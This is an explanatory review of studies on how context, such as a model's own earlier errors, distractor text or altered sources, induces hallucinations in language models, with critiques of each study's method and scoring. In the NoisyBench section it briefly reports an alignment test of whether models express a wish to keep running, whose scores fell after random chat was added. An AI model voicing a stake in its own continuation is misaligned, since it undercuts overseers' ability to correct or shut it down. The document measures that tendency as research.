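In a reasoning trace, a model's own earlier steps may be the context that misleads it. To test this, researchers locate a false step and then remove or change what came before it.

### Asking about the false step separately

In July 2026, Hu and colleagues applied this idea to 2,500 maths problems. They tested two models with 4 billion parameters, Qwen3 4B Instruct and Qwen3 4B Thinking, and used the much larger Qwen3 235B as the judge model. The procedure has four steps:

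1. The tested model writes a reasoning trace and an answer.
2. If the answer is wrong, the judge finds the first false sentence that led the reasoning astray.
3. If that sentence contradicts the problem or an earlier step, the judge calls it a context conflict. Otherwise it calls the sentence a factual error and rewrites it as a question that makes sense by itself.
4. The tested model answers the new question without the original problem or trace. A wrong answer means a knowledge gap. A right answer means that the original error was a context-sensitive factual hallucination.

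For example, one trace in the paper correctly lists the proper divisors of 220 but adds them up to 304 instead of 284. If the model answered 284 when asked for that sum alone in a separate question, the original error would count as context-sensitive.

| Outcome for Qwen3 4B Instruct | Judged by Qwen3 235B | Judged by gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 66.3% | 64.4% |
| Context conflict | 7.1% | 10.2% |
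| Knowledge gap | 3.8% | 4.4% |
| Context-sensitive factual hallucination | 22.8% | 21.0% |

Context-sensitive errors made up 68% of all errors with the first judge and 59% with the second. The Thinking model made fewer errors and had very few knowledge gaps, but most of its errors were also context-sensitive.

The judge's instructions define a "factual" error unusually narrowly, as a mistake in arithmetic, algebra or the use of a theorem, and give 7 × 8 = 54 as an example. The result is therefore about mathematical mistakes and provides little evidence about invented people, dates or events.

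### How many errors would disappear by chance

A right answer to the separate question doesn't prove that the context caused the original error, because some answers change on any second attempt, as in the padding experiment. Suppose a model gets a calculation right 70% of the time regardless of context. If we collect its errors and ask again, about 70% of the new answers will be right.

The accuracy for a single step is probably much higher than 70%, since the model solved two thirds of the problems and each takes several steps. This makes the objection stronger. If step i has a probability pᵢ of being right in any context, the expected share of errors that disappear on asking again is

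Σ (1 − pᵢ) pᵢ / Σ (1 − pᵢ).

Suppose a model does 1,000 calculations. It always gets 3 of them wrong, and it gets each of the others right 98% of the time. It will make about 23 errors and correct about 85% of them on a second try. In the experiment, the model retried only its factual errors, which occurred in 26.6% of the problems, and corrected 86% of them. Chance alone could therefore produce this result.

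Hu and colleagues don't describe repeating either the separate question or the original step. To check whether the error was random, they could have cut the trace just before the false sentence, had the model write the next step perhaps 50 times, and asked the separate question 50 times too. If the model is wrong 5% of the time in both conditions, the original error was probably a random slip. If it is wrong 60% of the time in the trace and 5% of the time on the separate question, the context is the likely cause. The original error shouldn't be one of the 50 attempts, because the judge selected it for being wrong.

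The separate question and the original trace also need to include the same amount of working. The model may have done a sum in half a line of the original trace but have room to write it out in full when asked separately. That extra working could make the question easier, even if distraction played no part in the original error.

This control is practical. Rodionov and colleagues used similar resampling to study shortened traces, and *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes an experiment that sampled 32 continuations from each of nine points in a wrong solution. But that experiment scores the final answer and has no separate question for comparison.

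Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*, took failed solutions to competition maths problems from a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, and resampled from the last valid step before the error. Gemini 3 Pro and human checkers located the errors. For more than 20% of the failed traces, at least one new continuation reached the right answer, so the earlier steps had not made failure inevitable. The model's next-token probabilities were also unusually spread out where errors began, as one would expect if some errors were unlucky draws. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) also supports this explanation, finding that when a model rewrote a solution from partway through, correct answers recurred more often than wrong ones.

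Context may still have caused some of the errors, but the test doesn't distinguish those from random ones, so the figure of nearly 70% is an upper limit on the share that context caused.

Hu and colleagues also trained the Instruct model to favour steps that agreed with its other attempts at the same problem. The share of problems with context-sensitive errors fell from 22.8% to 16.9%. But random errors also tend to differ between attempts, so this training could reduce them just as well.

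An experiment in the paper's appendix compares the same problems from three maths benchmarks with and without irrelevant conditions inserted by Qwen3 235B.

| Benchmark | Instruct, original → altered | Thinking, original → altered |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 89.7% → 75.1% | 94.8% → 81.5% |
| MATH-500 | 78.0% → 71.2% | 86.2% → 80.2% |
| DeepScaleR | 59.6% → 51.2% | 63.9% → 57.7% |

Accuracy fell by an average of 9.9 percentage points for the Instruct model and 8.5 for the Thinking model. This is good evidence that irrelevant text lowers these models' accuracy, but it can't show that their own earlier steps do the same, because the distractors came from another model and only the final answers were scored. Qwen3 235B also had to keep the correct answers unchanged, and the paper describes no independent check that it did.

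### Snowballing from an early answer

An early error can also lead a model to make new false claims to support it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) calls this hallucination snowballing. It goes further than the repeated wrong references in HalluHard.

Researchers asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three kinds of yes-or-no question, 500 of each: whether a number is prime, whether any US senator represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a list of flights connects two cities. The models nearly always started with "yes" or "no" and then justified that answer. In one reply, GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677. In a new chat, it correctly said that 13 is not a factor of 9677.

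ChatGPT got 60% of the questions wrong and GPT-4 got 83%. When asked separately about the false claims in their explanations, ChatGPT rejected 67% of them and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Random slips are a weaker explanation here than in the maths study, because the models always chose the most probable token. The error rates also barely changed when the researchers allowed more randomness.

The prime number questions have a different problem. Every number in the set was prime, so "no" was wrong for the first question and right for every later question about a factor. A model that always said "no" would seem to make a mistake and then recognise it. Adding some questions about true factors would have tested for this. The senator and flight questions are better evidence, because the model had to say "yes" first and then reject its own claim.

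When Zhang and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to the prompt so that the models would reason before answering, the average error rate fell from 60% to 9% for ChatGPT and from 83% to 4% for GPT-4. Snowballing still occurred in 55 of GPT-4's 58 remaining errors. Current reasoning models usually write a trace before they answer, which removes the main trigger in this experiment, answering first, but a false step in the trace can still cause snowballing.

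A 2026 experiment in *From Architecture to Output* tested snowballing by replacing the first error in an answer. Three models (gpt-oss-120b, Qwen3.6 27B and ALLaM 2 7B) answered 200 obscure questions from SimpleQA. The researchers selected 111 answers in which a wrong fact led to further claims, replaced that fact and had the model continue from there.

With the correct fact in place, the share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. Replacing the wrong fact with a different wrong fact worked about as well, so the drop is not strong evidence for snowballing. Among the 97 answers where the model continued in both conditions, 54.6% had no later errors after the correct fact and 60.8% had none after the new wrong one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

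How the researchers selected the answers may explain much of the improvement. They chose answers in which the model had already built on its error, and nearly all of these contained a later false claim, so any fresh continuation would probably contain fewer false claims. The models also usually lacked the knowledge to answer correctly, getting only 2 of the 111 questions right when asked again in a new chat. Zhang and colleagues had found errors that the models could recognise, but on these obscure facts the models rarely knew a right answer that the context could suppress.

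### Errors planted in earlier turns

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) measures the effect of past mistakes directly, using a task that requires almost no knowledge beyond the prompt. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 common words a number from −99 to 99. In each turn, the user names a word and the model adds that word's number to a running total.

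The researchers altered the chat history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier totals was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. A new answer can still be correct if it builds on an old error. If the history gives the total as 60 when it should be 57, and the next number is 10, then 70 is a correct update.

Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose, which is the self-conditioning that Fan and colleagues suspected in HalluHard. Even when the history had no errors, smaller models from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families were less accurate at turn 100 than at the start, so length also reduced their accuracy. Larger models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3 were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but were less accurate when the history contained errors.

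This is much stronger causal evidence than a correlation between early and late mistakes, because the histories had the same length and format and differed only in how many totals were wrong. The experiment measures the loss of accuracy in looking up and adding numbers after errors that the researchers chose.

The result seems to conflict with the TriviaQA chats, where Gemma 3 1B did not make errors more often as its wrong answers accumulated. This may be because each total depends on the previous one, whereas the trivia questions were unrelated. The model can also check the planted errors against the dictionary. A model that lacks the answer to a trivia question cannot detect that its earlier reply was wrong, so it may not detect a pattern of errors to continue.

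Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. Reinforcement learning may make a model less inclined to continue a pattern, and the software removed the thinking from earlier turns. They read the traces and found that the models didn't refer back to their earlier answers. The models may therefore have ignored the bad history, so the result doesn't show that they could use a flawed history safely.

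Gemma 3 models that reasoned step by step, with their earlier reasoning left in the chat, still made more errors when the history contained errors. Asking models to recheck the total at each turn helped Gemma 3 at first but used up its context sooner, and it barely helped the Qwen3 thinking models. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, though it suits only tasks that don't need the older ones.

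### Wrong solutions to the same problem

Reasoning models do worse when the earlier error concerns the problem they have to solve. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models a problem with one or two wrong solutions in the prompt and told them to verify each solution before writing a new one. The table shows the accuracy of five of the models on two of the eight tasks. To save money, they tested the commercial models only on competition maths.

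| Model | AIME 2025: alone / one wrong draft / two | GPQA-Diamond: alone / one wrong draft / two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 87.5% / 81.7% / 82.7% | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% / 90.4% / 92.3% | Not tested |
| gpt-oss-120b | 66.8% / 55.3% / 40.4% | 58.2% / 35.7% / 31.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 51.9% / 18.8% / 20.7% | 47.0% / 16.9% / 13.2% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% / 31.3% / 31.3% | 57.6% / 34.2% / 23.3% |

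The AIME scores come from only 13 hard problems with 16 attempts each, so the small losses for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are uncertain. The losses for the other three models are large on both tasks. Correct drafts generally improved accuracy, so the extra length can't be the main cause of the losses.

Telling the models that the draft was wrong didn't remove its influence either. On a puzzle that asks for an expression equal to 24, their new attempts still resembled the wrong draft more closely than attempts written without a draft did. Thinking therefore protected models in the running-total task, where they could work without their earlier answers, but protected them much less against a plausible wrong solution to the same problem. Most of the models read drafts written by other models, so their own failed attempts may affect them differently.

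Deleting all errors from the history can hide information that the model needs. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this in November with agents, which are models that act through software tools. After each agent put a wrong entry in a plan, they stopped it, changed its history, and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 take over. The score was the share of unfinished entries (up to three) that ended up correct.

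A truthful note giving the error and the right value raised this share to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note of the same length. When the researchers instead rewrote the history as if the agent had entered the right value, but left the wrong one in the plan, the share fell to 44%, compared with 50% for the unedited history. The right value was in the context in both cases, so its presence alone doesn't explain the results. The share probably fell because the rewritten history made the entry look finished. These figures measure task success, but they show that a false history can do harm even when it contains the right answer.

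### Checking each step against a source

In *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026) had two models answer questions about news articles, then used Qwen3 32B to judge whether the article supported each sentence of the models' reasoning traces. They included traces that ended in a correct answer.

| Share of responses | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | Qwen3 1.7B |
|---|---|---|
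| The article supports the final answer | 67.4% | 92.0% |
| The article supports every sentence of the trace | 6.0% | 28.4% |
| The article supports every key sentence | 39.1% | 52.9% |

The key sentences are the ones most relevant to the answer. For both models, a supported answer often came with unsupported reasoning. But a single unsupported sentence makes a trace fail this test, so long traces fail easily. The figure of 6.0% therefore doesn't mean that most sentences were false. If every trace had 30 sentences and each sentence independently had a 91% chance of being supported, only about 6% of traces (0.91³⁰) would pass.

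Both models are very small, and the test has no version with the earlier steps removed. An unsupported sentence may come from misreading the article rather than from the earlier reasoning, so these rates may include hallucinations that are not context-induced.

Nie and colleagues then took cases where the original answer was correct and had GPT-5.2 turn the unsupported steps into new questions. GPT-5.2 wrote five questions for each case, and the researchers kept the one that produced the most errors in five attempts. The models gave unfaithful answers to 59.5% and 48.8% of the selected questions. Because of this selection, the rates overstate how often a false step would cause trouble later. The selection may also explain why the results seem to contradict the maths study, in which a model usually got the separate question right. The results do show that a model can answer correctly and still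 have a misunderstanding that affects its answer to the next question.

Training that rewards only final answers can also increase hallucinations in a model's reasoning. Nie and colleagues found this with the 1.5-billion-parameter model, even though the share of faithful answers rose from 66.2% to 77.3% across five datasets.

The reasoning steps behind wrong answers can differ in ways that affect how to repair them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 312 papers and reports, compares two examples. In one, a model calculates the remainder of 1024 divided by 33 as 29 instead of 1 and uses it in later products, so everything that depends on it needs correcting. In the other, a model makes a false inference that it never uses again, then chooses an answer that contradicts its earlier valid steps. Scoring only the final answers marks both as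 wrong without showing that only the first error spread.

Step-level evidence can show where a false claim entered, whether later steps used it and whether a correct answer rests on it. Locating the error takes some judgement. Two people independently annotated 48 traces for Yu and colleagues, and in 41 they agreed on the position of the first error or that there was none. Establishing the cause of an error, rather than just its position, requires repeated attempts with and without the earlier steps.

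## The same disturbance applied to several kinds of task

Experiments have not shown which kinds of task are most vulnerable to added text, because they used different added text, models and scoring. A fair comparison requires one team to add the same text to every task, use the same models throughout and compare each task's score with its score without the added text. Even then, the tasks usually consist of different questions, so a larger drop on one may come from harder questions rather than the type of task.

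### Eleven benchmarks with three kinds of distractor

Lee and colleagues built NoisyBench, published in January 2026, for this kind of comparison. It combines eleven existing benchmarks in four groups:

- retrieval questions, which come with documents (SealQA, MultihopRAG and MuSiQue);
- reasoning (BBEH-Mini, AIME25 and GPQA-Diamond);
- "alignment", which covers social stereotypes (BBQ) and whether a model expresses self-awareness or a wish to keep running;
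- tool use, in which the model serves the customers of a shop or an airline (TauBench).

Seven reasoning models from 2025 answered the questions both without distractors and after random documents, random chat histories, or hard negatives. The table gives some of Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores.

| Benchmark | Clean | Random documents | Random chat | Hard negatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultihopRAG | 84.0 | 81.0 | 82.8 | 33.0 |
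| SealQA | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.8 | 64.0 |
| AIME25 | 87.7 | 81.3 | 83.3 | 83.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 | 69.8 |
| BBQ | 94.0 | 90.0 | 84.0 | 60.5 |
| Wish to keep running | 84.4 | 79.3 | 53.7 | 82.5 |
| TauBench, shop | 74.8 | 70.4 | 40.0 | 25.2 |

Which tasks are most affected depends on the disturbance. Random chat barely changed the MultihopRAG score, but it lowered the score on the self-preservation test by 31 points and nearly halved the shop score. Hard negatives lowered the MultihopRAG score by 51 points and the self-preservation score by only 2.

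The four groups don't predict the size of the drop well either. With hard negatives, Gemini lost 1.6 points on SealQA but 51.0 on MultihopRAG, which is in the same group. It lost 8.0 points on the airline half of TauBench and 49.6 on the shop half. The ranking of tasks by points lost also changes with the model. With hard negatives, DeepSeek R1 lost 6.7 points on MultihopRAG and 34.6 on AIME25, while Gemini lost 51.0 and 4.5.

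The disturbance was also less uniform than the design suggests. The hard negatives for the retrieval questions came from the original benchmarks, while Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the others. Most distractors were longer than 12,000 tokens, but those for AIME25 were noticeably shorter, which may be one reason Gemini's score there held up.

Scoring may be another reason. For most of the benchmarks, a question counts as solved if at least one of k attempts is right, and k is 8 where the original benchmark doesn't define it. Suppose a distractor lowers a model's chance of success on each attempt from 60% to 30%. The chance of at least one success in eight independent attempts falls only from 99.9% to 94.2%. For tool use, all k attempts have to succeed, so if k is more than 1, the same disturbance lowers the score by a larger proportion.

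### What the lost points consist of

These task scores aren't hallucination rates, since an agent can lose a point on TauBench by cancelling the wrong order without saying anything false. But some lost points do involve hallucination. In a printed example from BBQ, a lawyer and a bartender discuss how they ended up in their jobs, and the model has to say who did very well at school, which the question doesn't reveal. Without added text, the model correctly replied that it couldn't answer. After a random document was added, it chose the lawyer without evidence, because bartenders in "stereotypical narratives" tend not to be academic.

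Another failure printed in the paper is more debatable. The question is which of two parents strictly obeys their husband, and the expected answer is again that there isn't enough information. The model's reasoning mentions a story in the hard negative in which one of them, Noor, listens to her husband and accepts his view. If the story is actually in the context, it gives some support for choosing Noor, though not for "strictly". Lee and colleagues used a language model to filter out distractors that changed the correct answer, but this one seems to have come close to doing so.

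The paper also cites drops in BBQ scores, from 94.0 to 60.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 93.0 to 33.7 for DeepSeek R1, as evidence that random text makes models misaligned. The results table lists both drops under hard negatives. Random documents and chats lowered the two models' scores by only 4 to 10 points.

### The headline drop of 80.6%

The paper's abstract reports a drop of up to 80% in state-of-the-art models. The exact figure, 80.6%, is for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model, tested with hard negatives. Gemini 2.5 Pro's largest drop was 38.3%.

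Both figures compare harmonic means. For n scores x₁ … xₙ, the harmonic mean is

n / (1/x₁ + 1/x₂ + … + 1/xₙ).

A score near zero can dominate a harmonic mean because its reciprocal is so large. The small model's score on the retail half of TauBench fell from 10.2 to 0.8. The reciprocal of 0.8 is 1.25, while the reciprocals of the other ten scores add up to 0.49. The drop calculated from this row of the table therefore varies greatly with the type of average used.

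| Average for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Clean | Hard negatives | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean of all 11 scores | 32.4 | 6.3 | 80.6% |
| Harmonic mean without the shop score | 41.5 | 20.3 | 51% |
| Arithmetic mean of all 11 scores | 48.5 | 26.8 | 45% |

If the model had scored 1.6 on the shop tasks instead of 0.8, the headline drop would have been about 70%. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose scores were all well above zero, the arithmetic mean falls by 29%. These are still large losses, but an 80% drop in the harmonic mean doesn't mean the model lost 80% of its correct answers.

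### Distractors that resemble the question

Lee and colleagues also measured how similar each distractor was to its question, using embeddings (lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning), and sorted the pairs into five bins by similarity. As similarity rose across the bins, accuracy fell and the models wrote more reasoning tokens. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer outputs, so the extra reasoning probably came from the models treating similar text as useful.

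This fits the findings that related errors in a dialogue history did more harm than unrelated ones, and that on-topic sentences affected maths problems more than off-topic ones. But the bins mix all three kinds of distractor, and the most similar pairs were probably mostly hard negatives, which also differ from random chats in other ways, including who wrote them and how long they are. A cleaner test would give each question several hard negatives of the same length but varying similarity.

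In a separate experiment, the researchers combined random documents, random chat and hard negatives without increasing the total amount of text. Scores fell further than with any one kind alone, so the content affected scores even when the length was fixed.

### The same change in three kinds of reasoning

Gupta, Liu and Zou offer an explanation for the shifting order of tasks in *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models* (November 2026). They wrote 200 problems per condition for each of three kinds of task and changed only the presentation. Maths problems required a numerical answer, "context" problems required following a chain of linked facts, and analogy problems required inferring a hidden rule from examples and applying it to a new pair. They tested five open-weight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. The table shows the average change in accuracy, in percentage points.

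| Change to the prompt | Maths | Linked facts | Analogies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences from different problems mixed together | −34.4 | −14.2 | −31.2 |
| One needed detail implied instead of stated | −7.9 | −36.9 | −11.3 |
| An extra arithmetic task alongside | −3.2 | −2.9 | −6.4 |

A different task was most vulnerable in each row. Distractors that closely resembled the target problem lowered accuracy in maths and especially in analogies, but not in linked-facts problems. Gupta, Liu and Zou point out that the names in a linked-facts question identify the right chain, so the model can ignore the others. In an analogy problem, each distractor contains examples of a different rule, which the model could easily apply by mistake. A similar distractor therefore lowers accuracy most when nothing in the question marks it as irrelevant. The study measured only accuracy, and about half of the answers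 to the analogy problems were already wrong before any change.

In a 2024 study of task switches, Gupta and colleagues found the same dependence on the target task with ordinary chat histories. They put six turns of news summarisation before either algebra questions or film reviews to classify. Algebra accuracy fell by 8% to 23% in relative terms across the four models, although the drop for GPT-3.5 was within the margin of error. Accuracy on film reviews changed by less than 2%.

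Adding whitespace to a prompt affected some tasks more than others. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (Du, Tian and colleagues, 2025) inserted up to 30,000 whitespace tokens between the information needed to solve a problem and the question. At full length, GPT-4o lost 7.0 points on school maths, 3.1 on code and 1.0 on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. Claude 3.5 lost 6.0 on the maths and 67.6 on MMLU, while Gemini gained 6.2 on the maths.

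Claude's MMLU score at that length was 14.6%, well below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Many of its replies were therefore probably refusals or didn't name an option, so the drop in its score is weak evidence of false claims. Whitespace can also lead a model to contradict itself. In one printed reply, the model worked out that x₂ = 100, then wrote that it didn't have the value of x₂ and couldn't solve the problem.

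### The same facts with different instructions

In all these comparisons, the questions differ between tasks. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) kept the facts the same and varied the task. They first established a model's existing answer to a question, such as what made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars. Then they gave the model a passage that agreed with this answer or contradicted it, either plausibly (Mars's gravity made the grooves) or absurdly (a dance party made them).

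When the task was to copy the sentence that answered a question, the contradiction hardly mattered. When GPT-5.2 had to ignore the passage and answer from memory, it scored 89.2% with an agreeing passage, 33.7% with a plausible contradiction and 71.8% with an absurd one. When it had to answer only from the passage, it scored about 31 points lower with the absurd contradiction than with an agreeing passage. The model could thus rely on the same passage too much in one task and too little in the other.

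Neither error is necessarily a false statement about the world. In the memory task, an answer counts as correct if it matches what the model believed beforehand. The plausible passages come from datasets whose questions have more than one acceptable answer, so a model that switches may have moved from one defensible answer to another. Still, the scores show that telling a model to ignore a passage doesn't remove the passage's influence, even in a strong model from late 2025.

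### Models that correct their source

In most experiments with false passages, the model makes an error when it repeats the falsehood. In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) instead count it as an error when the model corrects the falsehood, which they call a harmful factuality hallucination. For example, if a text calls Confucius a US philosopher and the model's summary calls him Chinese, the summary is true but contradicts its source.

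The researchers altered names and other entities in 1,000 Wikipedia texts, then had eight models summarise the texts, rephrase them or answer questions about them. One method, called "soft", adds random noise to a name's embedding and substitutes the nearest word. Another has GPT-4o choose a similar name, such as Isaac Newton for Albert Einstein. The table shows GPT-4o's results on texts altered by the soft method.

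| What appeared in the output | Summary | Rephrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Only the original name | 5.35% | 10.47% |
| Only the altered name | 10.66% | 41.62% |
| Both names | 0.65% | 1.58% |
| Neither name | 83.34% | 46.33% |

The first row gives GPT-4o's rate of harmful factuality, which is about twice as high for rephrasing as for summaries. But a summary leaves out most names, and a model can't correct a name it doesn't mention. Among the names that appeared in some form, GPT-4o restored the original more often in summaries (32%) than in rephrasing (20%). GPT-4o is also unusual, since six of the eight models had a higher rate in summaries even before any adjustment for omissions.

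The same adjustment changes the effect of position. In summaries, GPT-4o restored 11.81% of altered names from the first quarter of a text and 0.97% from the last quarter. Li and colleagues suggest that models may pay more attention to early text, or that Wikipedia articles put the important facts first. The second explanation seems to account for much of the gap, since summaries left out 95% of the late names. In rephrasing, where omissions were much rarer, the rates were 17.98% for the first quarter and 13.67% for the last.

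For question answering, the models chose between the original and the altered name. GPT-4o chose the altered name, which the text supported, 53.68% of the time. The remaining 46% is not directly comparable to the much lower rates for summaries, because the model had to pick one of two names and could not leave the name out, and guessing alone would give 50%. The printed prompt lists the original name as option A and the altered one as option B, so a preference for the first option would look like a correction.

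The names chosen by GPT-4o led to fewer corrections, at 2.11% in summaries and 2.28% in rephrasing, and 67.27% of answers followed the text. The soft method replaces even a multi-word name with a single word, and some of its results may read like typing errors, which a model would naturally correct.

Because all these errors are measured against the source, a model could write "Confucius was a Chinese philosopher" after both the original text and the altered one, and the sentence would be faithful in the first case and a hallucination in the second. A model that always copied its source would make no errors on this test but would do very badly on a test of factual accuracy. Telling GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 to use only the given text roughly halved their error rates, which suggests that they often corrected the text because nobody had told them not to.

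### Summaries and translation

Other work on summaries suggests that output length is a source of error. *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation* (2025) found that for most of the models tested, the last part of a summary was the least faithful to the document. In short summaries, the decline was about the same whether the input had 1,000 or 8,000 tokens. Longer summaries got worse towards the end. The model's own text might be responsible, since more of it precedes each later sentence, but the end of a summary may also cover different or harder material.

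Context is often useful in translation because a sentence doesn't always contain enough information. German has three words for "it", for example, and the right one depends on the noun it replaces. Mohammed and Niculae (2024), in *Context-Aware or Context-Insensitive?*, gave nine language models the five preceding sentences with their translations, then replaced that context with sentences from another document or random tokens. For EuroLLM 9B, a multilingual model, the quality score for English to German was 86.3 with the right context, 85.7 with the wrong document and 85.2 with random tokens. Llama 2 7B, an older and weaker translator, fell from 81.2 to 42.6 with random tokens.

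The results were less reassuring in a separate test of pronouns, in which the researchers kept the preceding sentences but replaced the noun a pronoun referred to with one of a different gender. EuroLLM's share of correct German pronouns fell from 29.6% to 21.8%. But the researchers still counted only the original pronoun as correct, so, as with the altered Wikipedia texts, a model that followed the changed context would not match the reference.

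Neither of these translation scores is a hallucination rate. *LLMs for Low-Resource Dialect Translation Using Context-Aware Prompting* (2025) reports one for translation between Bangla and Sylheti, a related language of Bangladesh and India. Annotators checked 200 sentences in each direction from five models. When the prompt included guidance on the dialect, 12.6% to 13.8% of outputs contained hallucinated or inconsistent content, compared with typically 15% to 17% for other prompts. The difference is small for samples of this size, but all five models had lower rates with the guidance. The guidance was relevant and correct, so this is evidence that good context helps, as it did in question answering.

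### Code

Irrelevant context shortens models' reasoning about code, as it does in maths. Rodionov and colleagues tested Qwen3.5 27B and gpt-oss-120b on 1,055 programming problems. When a problem followed an unrelated one in a chat, Qwen wrote nearly 3.6 times fewer reasoning tokens. When gpt-oss-120b had to solve two problems in one response, its accuracy also dropped noticeably.

*Refusing the Impossible* (Dasu, Kundu and Tan, 2026) separates faulty code from hallucinated code by whether a perfect debugger could fix it without replacing what it relies on. By this test, a sorting program that stops one item too early contains an error, while a program that imports a package nobody published contains a hallucination, because debugging cannot make the package exist.

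Seventeen open-weight models received 270 requests that no program could satisfy, and they produced hallucinated code for 54% of them. One request named an invented JavaScript package, dotenv-vault-lite, and 16 of the 17 models explained how to use it. On 91 similar requests that did have a solution, only 1 of 1,547 responses was a wrongful refusal, so the models were not refusing indiscriminately. About 43% of the hallucinations were in code that would compile and run, with the false claim in a comment or the explanation, so ordinary software tests could miss them.

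Most of this isn't context-induced hallucination, because the false premise is part of the request and removing it would change what is being asked. In the closest result, Dasu and colleagues found 21 points more hallucination when a prompt about a fictional package presented the task as routine work, such as writing an example for internal documentation, than when it asked a question. The routine wording gave the model less reason to check whether the package existed.

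## How the scoring method changes the measured effect

Like software tests, other scoring methods can miss hallucinations, and some also flag answers that are entirely true. Adding text to the context often changes an answer's length, wording and caution, and these changes affect many scores even when the answer is no less accurate.

### One answer under four rules

Suppose a benchmark includes the question "When did the Titanic sink?", with the reference answer "1912". A model replies: "The Titanic sank in April 1912 on its way from Southampton to New York. It carried 30 lifeboats." The model cites a museum page that gives the date and the route but doesn't mention lifeboats. The ship actually carried 20. The table shows how four rules would score this reply, the same reply with the right number of lifeboats, and a refusal.

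| Rule for flagging an answer | "30 lifeboats" (false) | "20 lifeboats" (true) | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't contain the reference answer | Not flagged | Not flagged | Flagged |
| It contradicts the reference | Not flagged | Not flagged | Not flagged |
| It makes a claim that the cited source doesn't support | Flagged | Flagged | Not flagged |
| At least one of several detectors fires | Flagged | Flagged | Flagged |

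None of the four rules separates the false reply from the true one, because neither the reference nor the museum page gives the number of lifeboats. Each rule is similar to one used in a real study. The TriviaQA chats were scored by matching replies to the reference, KnowMT-Bench's hallucination score counts contradictions, HalluHard checks cited sources, and Wei and colleagues combined several detectors.

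The scoring rule can also change which model looks better. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) tested systems that answer legal questions from retrieved documents. On expert-written questions, GPT-4 often had a slightly lower overall hallucination rate than GPT-5, but GPT-5 consistently made fewer claims that directly contradicted the evidence.

### Longer answers have more chances to fail

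If each claim has an independent probability p of being false, the chance that a response with n claims contains at least one false claim is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each claim independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, a rule that flags any response containing an error will flag 40% of responses with 10 claims and 54% of responses with 15. A conversation that only led a model to make 15 claims instead of 10, each as reliable as before, would seem to raise hallucination by 14 percentage points. This could happen in practice, since answers in KnowMT-Bench did get longer after a conversation.

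Real errors tend to cluster, which weakens the effect. Suppose a model makes no errors on half of the topics and has a 10% error rate per claim on the other half. The average is still 5%, but the response-level rate is 33% with 10 claims per response and 40% with 15.

OpenAI published both kinds of rate for four of its models from 2024 and 2025, measured on real ChatGPT traffic with web browsing available.

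| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-thinking | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| gpt-5-main | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

GPT-4o looks slightly worse than o3 when scored by claim and slightly better when scored by response. The differences are small, but o3 also made more claims per response, which would produce this reversal. The measured rate also depends on how severe an error must be to count. For gpt-5-thinking, the formula predicts a response-level rate of about 29%, far above the published 4.8%, probably in large part because the published rate counts only major errors.

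A claim-level rate avoids this arithmetic, but length can still affect it. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people. The share of correct claims fell from 94.5% in biographies of about 100 words to 90.5% in those of about 500.

Zhao and colleagues tested three explanations. When they planted an error in the first sentence, 91.2% of the claims in the rest of the biography were correct, against 90.8% without it. Lengthening the preceding text also made little difference. A 200-word section on a person's career was 92.5% correct after about 100 words on their early life and 92.3% after about 400. But the model was 2 to 3 percentage points more accurate when it wrote 200 words on each of two topics than when it wrote 400 words on one. They conclude that the model runs out of facts it can recall reliably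 and then adds less certain ones.

Text added to the context could raise even the claim-level rate just by making replies longer. Those errors would be real, but asking for a shorter answer might fix them better than cleaning up the context. HalluHard limits the problem by sampling at most five claims per reply, so a long reply has no more chances to fail than a short one. But the five claims from a long reply may still concern facts the model is less reliable on.

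### Word-overlap scores penalise full sentences

ROUGE-L finds the longest sequence of words that an answer and its reference share in the same order, allowing gaps. It then combines that sequence's share of the answer with its share of the reference. Researchers often count an answer as hallucinated if the result is below 0.3. If the reference has r words and an answer of n words contains them all in order, the score is

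2r / (n + r).

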